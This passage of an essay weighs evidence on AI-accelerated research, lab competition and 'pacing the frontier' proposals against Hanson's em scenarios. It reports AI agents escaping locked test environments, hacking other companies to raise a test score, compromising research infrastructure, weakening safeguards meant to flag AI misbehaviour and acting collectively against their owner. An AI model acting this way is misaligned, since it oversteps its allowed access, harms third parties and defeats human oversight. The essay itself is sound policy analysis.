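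The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking at the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

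But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. One would also expect AI to improve fastest on tasks with clear answers.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

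In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam says he thinks such forecasts are far too aggressive. He compares them with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark work predict tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt the 2027 date, but it is a weaker objection to the estimate of current speed, because agents that can only do short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if there are enough of those tasks.

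A speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times is tiny next to the thousandfold speed-up of Hanson's ems, but it bears on his forecast that AI would progress more slowly than the economy grew. AI research at Anthropic has sped up substantially while the economy's doubling time has hardly changed, presumably because an AI company can put its new workers on AI research long before they have changed the rest of the economy. The owners of the first ems could do the same. They would lack the feedback that comes from using the product as staff, but they would have complete researchers from the start. The estimate of 13 to 27 months assumed that AI research would only keep pace with the economy, so it looks more like an upper bound for a laboratory that gets the best ems first.

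### Has competition made developers hasty?

Some of the most direct evidence is from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is close to what the race models predict.

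The accidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. In November, EconoTimes reported that California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and that two of the company's coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A rushed developer would have accidents like these, but a careful one might too, if its models had become more capable than it realised. Nobody knows how many OpenAI would have had without competitors.

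Developers also judge for themselves whether they have reached their own danger thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. The evidence was ambiguous, so this doesn't prove that competition distorted anyone's judgement. But if reporting a crossing would delay a company,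 it has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as falling short of the threshold, and so would a laboratory run by ems.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who say that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one laboratory from slowing down. These employees know the business, but blaming rivals is also convenient for them. Consistent with their account, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that its rivals could use what it knows, and that its lead depends partly on secrecy.

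All this is fairly good evidence that developers feel rushed and that at least one shortened its tests, but much weaker evidence that the rush caused any particular accident.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has also stopped some work unilaterally. On July 20, it shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while some other research continued. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

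So a leading company can stop for a week or two without waiting for its rivals. But both pauses followed accidents, and an accident that lets agents loose on other companies' computers exposes the developer to lawsuits and embarrassment. The race models describe a different kind of danger, in which everyone shares the harm and the winner keeps most of the gain. We can't tell from two short pauses whether a company would stop for that kind of danger before anything had gone wrong.

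OpenAI's September report also shows that restricting one model may do little to slow a company down. In August the company found early signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing used for this class of model in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but the computing used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

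This supports the earlier argument that a ban on AI research would reduce a country's output only slightly at first, since the resources can go elsewhere. Ems would be at least as easy to redeploy as chips, because an em barred from AI research could design power stations instead. But anyone who wanted to break the ban could move the ems back just as quickly. Redeployed ems might also do other work that helps AI, such as designing faster chips.

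OpenAI has put more people on safety too. Its measure of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the July incident.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.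 By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The letter asks the US government only to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. OpenAI's statement of support, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is just as conditional. It says that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. By September, some leaders wanted to slow down sooner. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei (2026) also called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same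 access as employees.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

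*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the wait in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the simulation, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

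Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

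Other critics suspect the motive. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules written to protect it from competitors. The charge has some merit for outside testing and embedded evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. It fits the waiting period poorly, because the wait binds whoever has just trained the strongest model, and a company further behind could use the time to catch up. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that mainly wanted protection would probably want both.

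### Why not just stop?

Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but developers would also ask for common rules in a trust dilemma, where they rush only because they expect others to. Inspection alone may be enough to resolve a trust dilemma, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. Amodei asks for both inspection and legal limits, so we can't tell from the proposals which dilemma the companies think they are in.

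AI companies may also have reasons besides competition not to stop. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because AI would do so much good. In the terms of the race models, these views amount to high enmity towards some rivals and a belief that the risk is manageable. A leader who holds both views would keep going even if every American competitor offered to stop.

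Asking for regulation demands very little of a company, so what the companies have done alone is better evidence. So far this amounts to pauses of under three weeks, a 14-day wait and a training delay of six weeks or more. The pattern fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, but companies that think the danger is modest would also behave this way. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

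Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, the "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works, safety helps a developer compete, and the leader has less reason to cut it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so pushes others to go faster. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has measured which is larger.

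### What would change if the workers were emulations?

The race to the top depends on talented people being scarce. A company has to care what a brilliant researcher thinks about safety because she can work for only one employer and may choose another. If every laboratory could rent her em, losing one copy to a competitor would hardly matter. A laboratory could also restart her em from a copy saved before she began to worry. Letters like "Pacing the Frontier" would also have less force, unless a whole clan signed and no other clan could do the work.

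Unlike today's AI agents, ems would have a recognised stake in what they build, so they might demand a slowdown. If they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters, and a government would find it hard to ignore them. But if every copy had a vote, anyone with enough hardware could create a majority by making more copies. A state would more likely give votes to clans or restrict them to humans, which would leave ems relying on strikes and lobbying.

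Amodei describes the agents in the July incident as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. This is close to Shulman's superorganism, except that the group was working against its owner's wishes. It suggests that selecting workers for their willingness to accept deletion does not by itself make them loyal to their employer. One incident with language models is weak evidence about ems, because ems have human motives that their supervisors would understand much better. But it gives some support to Shulman's view that copies can act together on a large scale without the contracts and property that Hanson considers sufficient.

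Amodei's waiting period would work poorly in an em economy. It keeps a company's newest AI out of research, which slows the company because its best researchers are increasingly AIs. A laboratory full of ems would continue almost as before without the newest AI. To slow it down, a government would have to limit the ems' research directly or ration the computers they use for experiments. A 60-day wait would also last about 164 subjective years for ems running at 1,000 times human speed, and an economy that doubled monthly would grow fourfold during those 60 days.

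Politics might be the biggest difference. Nearly six months passed between Anthropic's call for the option of a pause in June and Amodei's outline of a law at the end of November, which is still only a proposal. In an economy that doubles every month, output would have grown about 64-fold in that time. A human government would have no realistic chance of writing rules after the danger became obvious, so it would have to pass them before the first ems went to work or let ems write them.
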